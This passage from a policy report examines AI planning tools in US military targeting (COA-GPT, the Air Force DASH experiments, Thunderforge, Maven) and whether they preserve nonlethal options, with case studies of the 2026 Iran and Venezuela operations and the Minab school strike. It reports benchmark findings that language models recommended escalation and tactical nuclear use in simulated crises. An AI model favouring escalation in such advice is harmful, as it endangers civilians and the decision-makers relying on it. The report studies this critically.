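3. **Situation.** They added the mission, a description of the terrain, and the type and position of every unit. In some runs the model also received a map image.
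4. **Draft.** Within seconds, the model produced a named plan with a short explanation and an order for each unit.
5. **Feedback.** A person asked for changes in ordinary language, and the model revised the plan.
6. **Simulation.** A modified version of the computer game StarCraft II played out the plan and scored it.

The test mission was to move 16 friendly units over a river, destroy all 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. A plan earned 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and for each enemy unit it neutralised. It lost 10 points for each friendly unit lost and for each retreat back over a bridge.

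The researchers generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times. Even without feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI methods. After feedback, the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert. The expert could redirect units throughout the game, while COA-GPT's units kept their first orders to the end. This may explain why COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods did.

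Goecks and Waytowich's template required the model to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and "distinguishable", meaning that it "must differ significantly from the others". Planners apply similar tests by hand. But Goecks and Waytowich sent the test mission with a request for "a single military course of action", so the model seems to have written each plan without any others to compare it with.

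The list of permitted orders limited the variety much more. The model and the human expert could each give a unit only two orders: move to a point and attack anything in its way, or attack a particular enemy unit. The model could vary the bridges, the groupings and the targets, but it had no order for jamming a radio or persuading the defenders to leave.

The score also favoured fighting. A plan in which the enemy withdrew and all 16 friendly units crossed safely would have earned 160 points. A plan in which the same units crossed, destroyed all 17 enemy units and lost five of their own would have earned 160 + 170 − 50 = 280. That scoring suited a mission to destroy the enemy. For a commander who only needed to reach the far bank, the first plan would have been better despite its lower score.

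The experiment offers one indirect sign of variety among the plans, the spread of their scores. The game is mostly deterministic, so the researchers attribute the spread to differences between the plans. The spread shrank as they gave feedback, probably because they gave every plan the same two instructions. In this test, human feedback made the plans better and apparently more alike. The scores are weak evidence of variety, though, since two very different plans can earn the same score.

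The Army was still experimenting with COA-GPT two years later. Researchers took it to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The Army hopes the system will cut planning time from hours or days to seconds.

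### The Air Force experiments

The US Air Force has published more figures than anyone else. In 2025 it ran three experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams built planning tools, and the Air Force compared the tools' results with those of military crews. It claimed that the tools in the first experiment of the summer made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

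In DASH 2, in July 2025, six industry teams and one military team built tools to find the best available weapon system "to destroy an identified target", according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). A general told reporters that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). These were courses of action in Stanley's sense, because the staff already had the targets, the aircraft and the weapons.

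The general, Robert Claude, added that some of the software's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. In the official account, the software was about as accurate as people, and its developers had only two weeks to build it.

Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who needed 30 seconds to check each solution would spend two and a half hours on a single problem, so someone has to shorten the list or write a rule that does. A rule that keeps the ten highest-scoring solutions could easily keep ten versions of the same strike.

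In DASH 3, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain faced harder problems that required them to plan sequences of actions, for example to reroute aircraft after damage to their base, investigate an unusual electronic signal or protect a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options met the same standard.

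The comparison between 97 and 48 percent is less impressive than it looks, because it compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers put the crews under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems and unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data. The company behind the best tool had reworked the whole briefing package so that its software could process it. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

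Ohlund's example of variety is a bomber that could approach its target from several directions. Each approach has its own risks and needs its own support, such as refuelling, cyber operations or attacks on air defences. Software can work through many of these combinations, which gives the crew alternatives if its first route closes. But every option is still a bomber attack, and the cyber operation only supports the bomber.

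In May 2026 the Air Force connected several of these tools in a two-week experiment called MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes one tool that recommends actions against a target. A second takes the resulting list of effects and ranks the capabilities that could create each one. A third adds supporting capabilities to each pair of effect and capability.

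If the target is the communications relay in the earlier example, the first tool might list two possible effects, destroying it and silencing it for six hours. The next might match a bomber to the first effect and a jamming aircraft to the second, and the last might add a tanker or an escort. If the first tool lists only destruction, the jammer can enter the plan later only as support for the bomber. Most of the variety among courses of action therefore depends on the first tool's list. These tools still allow a wider range of effects than DASH 2, where destruction was the only one available.

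Ohlund wants the software to consider "every possible multi-domain effect" and offer options to whichever commander has the authority to choose. He points out that an air battle manager cannot order a space or cyber effect but can prepare one as an option for a general. The results were still preliminary in June, when Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that analysts were still working on the data. One captain said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six in that time with the tool.

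| Test | Task | People | Software | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COA-GPT, 2024 | Cross a river and destroy the enemy in a game | One expert, 15 games | A plan within seconds | Best version scored 3.4 percent below the expert |
| DASH 2, 2025 | Choose weapons to destroy given targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Officially on par with people; some options unworkable |
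| DASH 3, 2025 | Plan sequences of actions | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 97 percent viable for the best tool, 48 percent for people |
| MASH, 2026 | List effects, match capabilities, add support | 1 tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 taskings in the same time | Analysis unfinished in June 2026 |

### Thunderforge and larger plans

Thunderforge comes closest to producing courses of action in the doctrinal sense. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave Scale AI the contract in March 2025, with the Indo-Pacific and European commands as the first users. The system is meant to draft operations plans, run automated wargames on courses of action, and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

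The contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, describes AI agents that "refine proposed courses of action". If people propose the courses of action, the variety depends mostly on them, and the software may only improve each proposal. An Indo-Pacific Command official said in Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* that the command planned to use Thunderforge in the second half of its annual Pacific Sentry exercise. No public account seems to describe the courses of action that the exercise produced.

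The most widely advertised result is that planning became 36 percent faster. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, reports that unnamed independent testers found that planning teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. The same number appears in sponsored material for a Scale AI booklet, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, where it applies to all "strategic and operational planning time". Mission analysis is the step in which planners work out what the mission requires, before they develop any courses of action. Finishing it sooner would leave more time to develop alternatives, but the figure does not measure how many alternatives planners produced.

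Tadross and Jonker (2026) write in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, on Scale AI's website, that agents will run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to validate courses of action. Such simulations should be good at estimating whether a missile reaches a ship, but they are probably much worse at estimating whether a broadcast persuades a garrison to surrender. A planner who accepts only options that the simulator has validated would therefore reject many nonlethal ones.

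### Why the share of workable options is a poor guide

The Air Force mainly measures quality by the share of options that are viable, assessing each option separately. Suppose one tool offers ten strikes on the relay that differ only in the aircraft's route, and all ten are viable. Another offers four strikes, three ways of jamming, two cyber operations and a plan to leave the relay alone and listen, and seven of these ten are viable. The first tool scores 100 percent and the second 70 percent, although the second gives the commander a much wider choice.

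It would not be hard to add a crude measure of difference that counts how many pairs of options differ in their basic approach. Ten options make 45 pairs. None of the first tool's pairs differ in this way, while 35 of the second tool's do. Someone would have to define the approaches, and officers would disagree about some cases, such as a strike that cuts the relay's power. But the measure could still be used to compare tools with each other and with human staffs.

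No such figure seems to be public for COA-GPT, the Air Force experiments or Thunderforge, and neither does a figure for how often the tools offer a nonlethal option that nobody requested. The designs of the tools and experiments give a partial answer. COA-GPT could order only movement and attack, and the task in DASH 2 was to destroy the target. The DASH 3 briefing included data on jammers, so the tools could have proposed jamming, but the published results do not break the options down by type.

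### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied how language models choose between force and restraint more closely than how they draw up lists of options. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds, Atalan and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios covering escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All the models treated countries differently, often recommending less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

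Developers have since replaced all seven models, so the ranking is out of date. The finding that models differ matters more, because a headquarters may not keep the same model for long. CSIS reports that Anthropic's models powered Maven's language features until the Pentagon moved in 2026 to remove the models after a dispute over terms of use. A replacement might draft more aggressive or more cautious options from the same prompt, and staffs might not notice the change.

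Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn they could choose anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 percent of the games. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under heavy pressure, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

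This striking result is limited evidence about planning software. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and the setting was a nuclear confrontation in which the models played leaders with a lot to lose. The models were also given restrained options and did not choose them, whereas a planning tool writes the list of options for somebody else. A model that never withdraws when playing a president might readily include withdrawal if a planner asked it for three different courses of action. A more relevant test would ask for several courses of action without mentioning restraint and count how many avoid force.

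### The case that software widens the choice

Human staffs are not a very high standard for comparison, because even before they had language models they often considered nonlethal means late or not at all. A tired staff under time pressure tends to fall back on what it knows. DASH 3 is the best evidence that software can help. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, who was unlikely to think of jamming. The briefing was about 20 pages long and included spreadsheets listing missiles and jammers with their probabilities of defeating a target. Ohlund said that people often forgot or misremembered this material when they had to decide, while the best tools retained all of it.

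The argument depends on those spreadsheets, which included probabilities for the jammers, so the software could compare jammers with missiles. Such probabilities are often missing for nonlethal means. With the same data, a tool may well be more likely than a junior crew to propose jamming, but it would have no such advantage in a headquarters without jamming data.

Language models, unlike older planning programs, also let anyone ask for something different. A planner can request an option that destroys nothing, or one that works without aircraft, in a single sentence and get a draft within a minute. A colleague could do the same but might need a day. Someone still has to think of asking, so this helps planners who already want alternatives more than those who don't.

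Better data on munitions stocks might also help. Stanley said in September 2026 that the war with Iran had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). If a planning tool showed how many scarce missiles each option would use, jamming or waiting could look more attractive, even to a commander with no particular interest in nonlethal means.

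The main reason for doubt is how people use a draft. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, said that some of the software's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and called them a good foundation. Her crew could improve such a plan much faster than it could write one. But a crew that starts with four nearly finished strikes will probably spend its time on the missing 20 percent of each, rather than write a fifth option of a different kind from scratch.

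## What do the US operations of 2026 show about nonlethal options?

US forces used cyber, space and electronic means in both of their major operations of early 2026, the raid on Venezuela in January and the war with Iran that began in February. Officials have described these means almost entirely as support for strikes and raids. Nobody appears to have identified a site that US forces jammed or hacked instead of bombing. Staffs often treated nonlethal means as an addition to strikes before they had Maven, so these operations do not show that the software caused this pattern.

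### The first 24 hours in Iran

US forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS reports that Maven helped, and calls the total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day, but CSIS does not name a campaign that reached it, so the comparison is hard to check.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds across a whole force, with many people working in parallel. Staffs may also have developed the targets long before, so the rate doesn't show how much thought each one received. It was about three times the average for the whole war, roughly 340 a day. A force that had prepared its list in advance would probably have such a peak at the start.

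General Dan Caine, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 2 March that the opening attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against "this particular target set", according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). He also said that strikes had neutralised hundreds of "pre-planned targets".

Officials who investigated one of the strikes told reporters that the demand for an overwhelming attack had shortened the time for finalising targets. Staffs in earlier conflicts spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets and assessing how each one served the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, staffs did much of this work in several minutes with Maven, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*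 (2026).

Both accounts could be true, because a staff may spend years building a target list and only minutes on the last check. Long preparation makes the list more trustworthy only if somebody keeps the files up to date, and a quick final check is most dangerous for the targets with the oldest files.

### Cyber, space and electronic means in Iran

A nonlethal action supports a strike if it helps the strike succeed, and replaces a strike if the commander no longer needs to carry it out. One action can do both, for different targets. Jamming a radar so that bombers can reach a missile factory supports the strike on the factory. If nobody then bombs the radar, the jamming has also replaced a strike on the radar.

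Caine said that Cyber Command and Space Command were the "first movers" in Iran, acting before the strikes to degrade Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond. Electronic attack aircraft also flew in the first wave. He said the two commands had continued to disrupt and confuse the enemy "in support of these kinetic operations". This is the plainest official description of the commands' role, and it leaves little doubt that their main purpose was to support the strikes.

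Breaking Defense (2026) noted that he gave no details of what Cyber Command did. Former officials and cyber operators told the publication that they expected the cyber mission to shift towards gathering intelligence as the war went on. That would resemble the option of listening to the communications relay in the earlier example, although the staff might have used the intelligence mainly to find more targets. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* discusses whether cyber operations are mostly useful for enabling a first strike or can also help to sustain physical effects later, both of which would be supporting roles.

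In one case, US forces used bombs or missiles where a nonlethal option was at least conceivable. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said at a briefing that they had struck Iran's equivalent of Space Command (DefenseScoop, 2026). They could perhaps have jammed its satellite links instead, but the briefing included no further details about the strike, so we cannot judge whether jamming would have been enough.

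### The raid on Venezuela

On 3 January 2026, US forces raided Caracas and seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* quotes Caine as saying that, as the US helicopters approached the coast, Space Command, Cyber Command and other agencies began "layering different effects" to "create a pathway". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects ‘at the Forefront’* reports that the 150 aircraft in the operation included Navy Growlers, which specialise in electronic warfare.

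President Trump said that most of the lights in Caracas had gone out because of "a certain expertise that we have" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Many people took this as a claim that Cyber Command had caused a blackout. RUSI is more cautious, because the public does not know whether the command carried out reconnaissance, disruption or both, and Venezuela's infrastructure was already precarious. Mark Cancian, a defence analyst at CSIS, told Fox News, "We don't really know what cyber did." If a cyber operation caused the blackout, it may have endangered people who depended on the power supply, and no public estimate of that harm seems to exist.

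The Venezuela raid is a better example of nonlethal action replacing lethal action than anything reported from Iran. US forces captured the main target, and joint doctrine has used detaining a person as an example of a nonlethal action. The operation as a whole was still violent, and Trump called it "deadly". Jamming and cyber operations may also have replaced strikes on some of Venezuela's air defences, but officials have not said which sites US forces left standing.

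CSIS mentions reports that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the capture, through an unspecified Palantir system, although it wrongly dates the capture to February. Neither CSIS nor any official has explained what the model did, so there is no basis for crediting software with the idea of a capture or the choice of cyber operations and jamming.

Public statements probably understate how often nonlethal means replace strikes. Officials like to talk about jamming that opened the way for a successful raid, but they have less reason to mention a building they decided not to bomb, and the means used instead may be secret. Their silence is therefore only weak evidence that replacement never happened, though it is somewhat better evidence that commanders do not regard replacement as the main use of these means.

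Interest in nonlethal options has grown. One official said after the raid that nonkinetic effects were at the forefront of everything the military does, and DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had set up a new team to work on them. The team could help commanders find alternatives to strikes. It could also help cyber units fit into strike plans, which would increase the use of nonlethal means without giving commanders more ways to avoid a strike.

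### The strike on the school in Minab

About an hour after the attack on Iran began, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. There is no final count.

The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that walls and new entrances separated it from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility. The site entered Maven with other potential targets and was among those recommended for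 the first day.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that staffs used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. Those images would date from around 2019, when the football pitch was already there, so either they were older than reported or staffs missed something visible in them.

The Pentagon began a full investigation of Minab in March. Officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for several months, but no report seems to have become public by early December. By then, the Army had briefed families on a different attack, an Iranian drone strike that killed six US soldiers in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism* describes a nearly 400-page report on that attack, which the Army had not published either.

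The best-supported finding on Minab therefore comes from a leak. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that Central Command officers had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two sources also told Reuters (2026) that outdated data may have been the cause. Later reporting is consistent with these accounts.

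The UN fact-finding mission on Iran has published findings, though it had less access to US records. It concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission found the school building was the intended point of impact and the missiles had not missed a nearby base. The mission also found that US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

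The UN account and the leaked one differ on what intelligence led to the strike. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that US forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without verifying it properly. The officials who described the Pentagon inquiry spoke of an old record of a military facility. A strike on a commander depends on recent information about where he is, whereas a strike on a headquarters can rely on a record that is years old. Staffs may have had both kinds of information, but no public source reconciles the two accounts.

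### What part did the software play?

Some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about a target, according to officials involved in the investigation. The officials did not explain why the staff expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. People familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts provide for.

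After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work said that they had already caught some anomalies. The addition suggests that Maven had no equivalent check in February.

Three sources alleged a different failure to CNN. They said senior US military officials had, for reasons of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. Neither the Pentagon nor the UN has published anything that confirms the allegation. CNN also reported that the military had delayed its intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

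If both accounts are right, one program probably gave warnings and another, used later in the process, did not. Staffs who saw a target in Maven might then have assumed that someone had already dealt with any problems. New automatic checks would do much more for people who were relying on the software to warn them than for people who had seen the warnings and carried on.

### Were there alternatives at Minab?

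The published accounts do not show whether anyone considered using another means, striking at another time of day or leaving the site alone. The closest they come is a description of the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff, whose reviews include mapping the civilian surroundings, estimating how many civilians are present and developing lower-risk strike options. These reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. The staff did not review the Minab site. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the site.

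The UN mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes, so it should not have been a target, and no nonlethal option could have corrected that mistake. However, developing alternatives makes somebody look at the site again with different questions. A planner who wanted to jam a naval headquarters would have to find out what it was transmitting, and might have discovered that the school was transmitting nothing of military interest.

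A strike at night, when the building was empty, would probably also have killed far fewer people, even if nobody had noticed the error. Caine said that US forces attacked in daylight because the operation depended on a "trigger event" that the Israeli military carried out. That explains the timing of the first wave, but staffs could perhaps have held back some missiles until dark, with some loss of surprise. It is unknown whether anyone suggested this.

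### "Humans make the final decision"

On 11 March, Cooper confirmed that US forces were using a variety of AI tools in the war, and said that humans always make the final decision on whether to engage a target. According to Sandboxx, he described the tools as a way to sift large amounts of data in seconds so that leaders could decide faster. The same day, Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had played a role in the Minab strike, citing the investigation.

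Cooper's statement is plausible, and nothing published about Minab contradicts it. The critics mainly fault the work done before the final decision. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires. A person who spoke to The Intercept (2026) said the normal standard is to corroborate the target with other intelligence and to check both the target and the civilians around it as close to real time as possible. If nobody had done this work, an officer could make the final decision about Minab conscientiously and still be wrong.

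The assurance also doesn't cover the choice of means. The officer chooses among the options on the screen, and someone else or the software's settings may already have excluded jamming.

### Other reasons for choosing strikes

The political objectives probably explain the reliance on strikes more than the software does. Hegseth said the mission was to destroy Iran's offensive missiles, missile production and navy, and to make sure it never had nuclear weapons. Jamming cannot destroy a navy, and before the attack officials had also asked staffs to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. Given this guidance, targeting staffs would have proposed mostly strikes even without Maven. Caine's version of the objective, to prevent Iran from projecting power outside its borders, left more room for nonlethal means.

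Officials above the targeting staffs made the larger choice between force and its alternatives. Caine said the build-up of forces was meant to give the president "credible options" but did not list them. Hegseth said US negotiators had repeatedly offered Iran a peaceful agreement and that Iran had stalled. Whether or not that account is fair, the president had decided to use force before any staff sent its final strike orders.

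Hegseth also promised "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement". Looser rules make strikes easier to approve, but they may also have made it easier to approve cyber operations, which slow approval had long held back. Their overall effect on the mix of lethal and nonlethal operations is therefore uncertain.

Munitions stocks are a weaker explanation for the opening days. A missile shortage should make jamming more attractive, but Caine reported that forces used tens of thousands of munitions in about two days, so stocks evidently did not limit them much. Cameron Stanley's remark about planning against the munitions inventory suggests that stocks may have mattered more later in the war.

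The cuts to civilian-harm staff are the best-documented change unrelated to software. Hegseth cut several teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people in total, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The Biden administration had built up these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per target, one person would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks, to review a thousand targets, while ten people would take a little over two working days. If the list was still changing in the last days of February, only the larger team could have kept up.

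Besides the staffing problem, officials described a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. Losing these reviewers would have mattered more for safer ways to strike than for nonlethal means, since the reported description of their work mentions only lower-risk strike options.

All these conditions changed at about the same time as the use of Maven spread, so nobody can separate their effects using the public record. That would require a log showing, for each target, which options staffs considered, which ones the software displayed, and why the unused ones were rejected. No such log is public. Central Command may have part of one, because Maven tracks targets as they move through the workflow, but the system might not record an option that nobody entered.

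## Which rules and software designs could preserve these steps?

None of the main US rules that apply to targeting software clearly requires it to show a nonlethal option. The rules concern weapons, budgets, testing and the drafting of doctrine, and the one text about targeting software itself mostly encourages commanders to use more of it. Software design offers more scope. A headquarters could have the software list every means that someone left out of a ranking and why, or save the rejected options for planners and investigators to examine later.

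### Doctrine's appendix on automation

The 2018 edition of the joint targeting publication has a five-page appendix on automation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call targeting automation "decision support technology", meaning computer systems that help staffs develop, record and share the information linking objectives to targets. They advise commanders to automate the steps of the targeting cycle where possible, for both deliberate and dynamic targeting, while still insisting on careful analysis.

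The drafters also warn against the temptation to rely on automation for expertise, because targeteers still have to understand the basic concepts themselves. They add that some parts of targeting do not suit automation, particularly those that use data that changes quickly or goes out of date. For example, when weather data passes directly from one machine to another, a planner might use it without understanding its weaknesses or knowing whether a forecaster had checked it. The drafters want staffs to ask experts whether automated data is suitable.

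The same reasoning applies to many nonlethal means. A jamming aircraft moves, a cyber unit can lose its access to a network overnight, and an enemy brigade can change the codes that analysts were reading. A specialist should check the entries for these means before anyone trusts a ranking. But the drafters do not draw this conclusion, and the word "nonlethal" does not appear in the appendix.

The passage on capabilities analysis comes closest to the subject. Staffs enter data for the pairings that the munitions models "or other weaponeering programs" cover. The programs then find the best pairings of weapon and platform "(or capability)", so that the commander needs as few forces as possible. "Capability" could include a jammer, but the automated step leaves out any means that no program covers. Minimizing forces could also disadvantage nonlethal means, because one bomber might destroy a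 relay that several aircraft would have to jam in shifts.

A tool that ranked only strikes would therefore be consistent with the appendix. Staffs should still consider every type of engagement in phase 3, but they could do that outside the tool, or skip the step. The appendix does contain one standard that could help, which is that tools should present data accurately and in a "consistently repeatable" way. A language model that gave two officers different options for the same target would probably fail that standard.

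Joint Publication 3-60 stated in 2018 that no single tool automated the whole targeting process. Maven has since come much closer to doing so, and the 2024 edition may have a revised appendix.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms that are crewed or remotely operated. Its guidelines aim to make failures less likely and less harmful. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive kept the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

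Maven's recommender suggests means for a target that a person has nominated but fires nothing itself, so it probably falls outside the directive unless the Pentagon treats the software and the weapons connected to it as a single system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right and updating the definition to match. The argument gets stronger as people do less between the detection and the shot. But a review process designed for missiles might then apply to every program that sorts a target list.

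Just Security, an online journal on law and security, published a narrower proposal in July 2026. It argues that the directive needs tighter definitions rather than an overhaul, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "agentic warfare" interchangeably.

Neither change would do much to preserve nonlethal options. A ranking that lists three bombers and no jammer may be what its designers intended, so a rule about failures would not apply to it. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive does not cover how the military uses AI or set specific protocols for testing it.

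A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The Pentagon could use the annual reviews to add a rule for recommendation software, though such a rule would fit more naturally in an instruction on targeting.

### The memo on Maven

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), which obtained the four-page memo, Feinberg wrote that the change would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and create clear lines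 of accountability. The passages journalists have quoted do not mention nonlethal means.

Testing standards matter most. Testers could give the software targets for which specialists have already found a workable nonlethal option, and count how often the software offers that option. If they measure only speed and the accuracy of strike rankings, a tool with no nonlethal options could get a perfect score.

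Manson (2026) reports in *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven* that the Army will manage all the Maven contracts. A contract can require a particular column on a screen, which every headquarters using the standard version would then have. Doctrine cannot impose such a requirement, since it advises commanders and has no authority over a software company.

The Pentagon seems likely to resist anything that slows the program down. Feinberg told the research and engineering office to adjust the timetable if any transition task would harm Maven's delivery to users. Emelia Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven had become so successful because it had "very little structure", and wondered whether its new status would stifle innovation (DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026)). Compulsory fields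 are the kind of structure she had in mind, so any proposal should include only a few.

A former senior defence official gave the same publication a reason to add some structure anyway. Maven could previously produce targets and hand them to people for review, but as a program of record it could become a platform on which staffs do their targeting. If review moves onto the same screen, reviewers will see only what that screen contains.

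### Changing doctrine and training

A November 2025 manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff sets out several ways to amend the automation appendix. One is a 100-day change, which is quicker than the 300-day revision. The drafters rewrite only the affected passages in 30 days, and the services and commands then have 30 days to comment. Drafters can also add or remove an appendix this way. Any member of the doctrine community can request a 100-day change at any time, and a division of the Joint Staff decides whether the request is small enough to qualify. The manual covers how people write doctrine, so it does not specify what a targeting tool must display.

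The manual also provides for "futures chapters" and appendices on emerging practices and possible future challenges. Joint doctrine is otherwise based on existing capabilities, so a check that no current software performs would fit better in a futures chapter at first, though it would have even less force there than in ordinary doctrine. A joint doctrine note, which covers a gap temporarily, could also be used.

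A passage in the main text of the targeting publication could also affect training and readiness reporting. Commands must draw their lists of essential tasks from the Universal Joint Task List, where each task cites a joint publication as its main source. If the targeting publication told staffs to check a software ranking for missing means, the Joint Staff could base a task on that instruction. Commands could then train for the task and report whether they were ready to do it.

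A rule preserving these steps would carry more weight in a Chairman's instruction than in doctrine. The instruction on target development would be the better place for it, because that instruction already sets standards for what a target folder contains. The August 2026 instruction on the Military Targeting Committee is probably the wrong place, since it covers a committee rather than the analysis of individual targets, although the committee could be a useful sponsor.

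Formal training on Maven has lagged behind its use. Probasco said that the services do not really start work on doctrine and training until a system becomes a program of record. Some doctrine writers have begun to learn the system. Major Steven McPherson, who leads a joint doctrine team at the National Guard Bureau, took a class on it in February.

The Joint Targeting School already has students list asset-target interactions, and the Army has planned an eight-hour course for Maven operators. A useful exercise combining the two would have students list the possible means themselves, then compare their list with the software's ranking for the same target and explain every difference. They would learn that a ranking can be incomplete, which is easy to miss if they only practise choosing from it.

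### A table of candidates with reasons

A commander who wanted to keep nonlethal options under consideration in an automated process could have the software show a table of candidate means before it ranks anything. The table would have a fixed row for each broad kind of means, including leaving the target alone. Each row would be marked ranked, excluded or unknown. An exclusion would need a checkable reason, and an unknown would need the name of the office that could supply the answer. The software would show the ranking only when every row had a status.

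For the communications relay in the earlier example, which the commander wants silent for six hours, the table might look like this:

| Means | Status | Reason or missing fact | Who could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | Ranked | | Weaponeer |
| Jamming aircraft | Ranked | Probability is a specialist's estimate | Electronic warfare officer |
| Cut the power | Excluded | Generator has fuel for three days | Intelligence analyst |
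| Cyber operation | Unknown | Options are on another network | Cyber liaison officer |
| Leave it and listen | Excluded | Brigade must not coordinate during the crossing | Operations officer |
| Other | Unknown | Nobody has proposed anything yet | Anyone on the staff |

Doctrine advises against arbitrary exclusions, but a commander can tell whether an exclusion is arbitrary only if someone has written down the reason. The table would record that reason and distinguish the four causes of omission, which look identical in an ordinary ranking.

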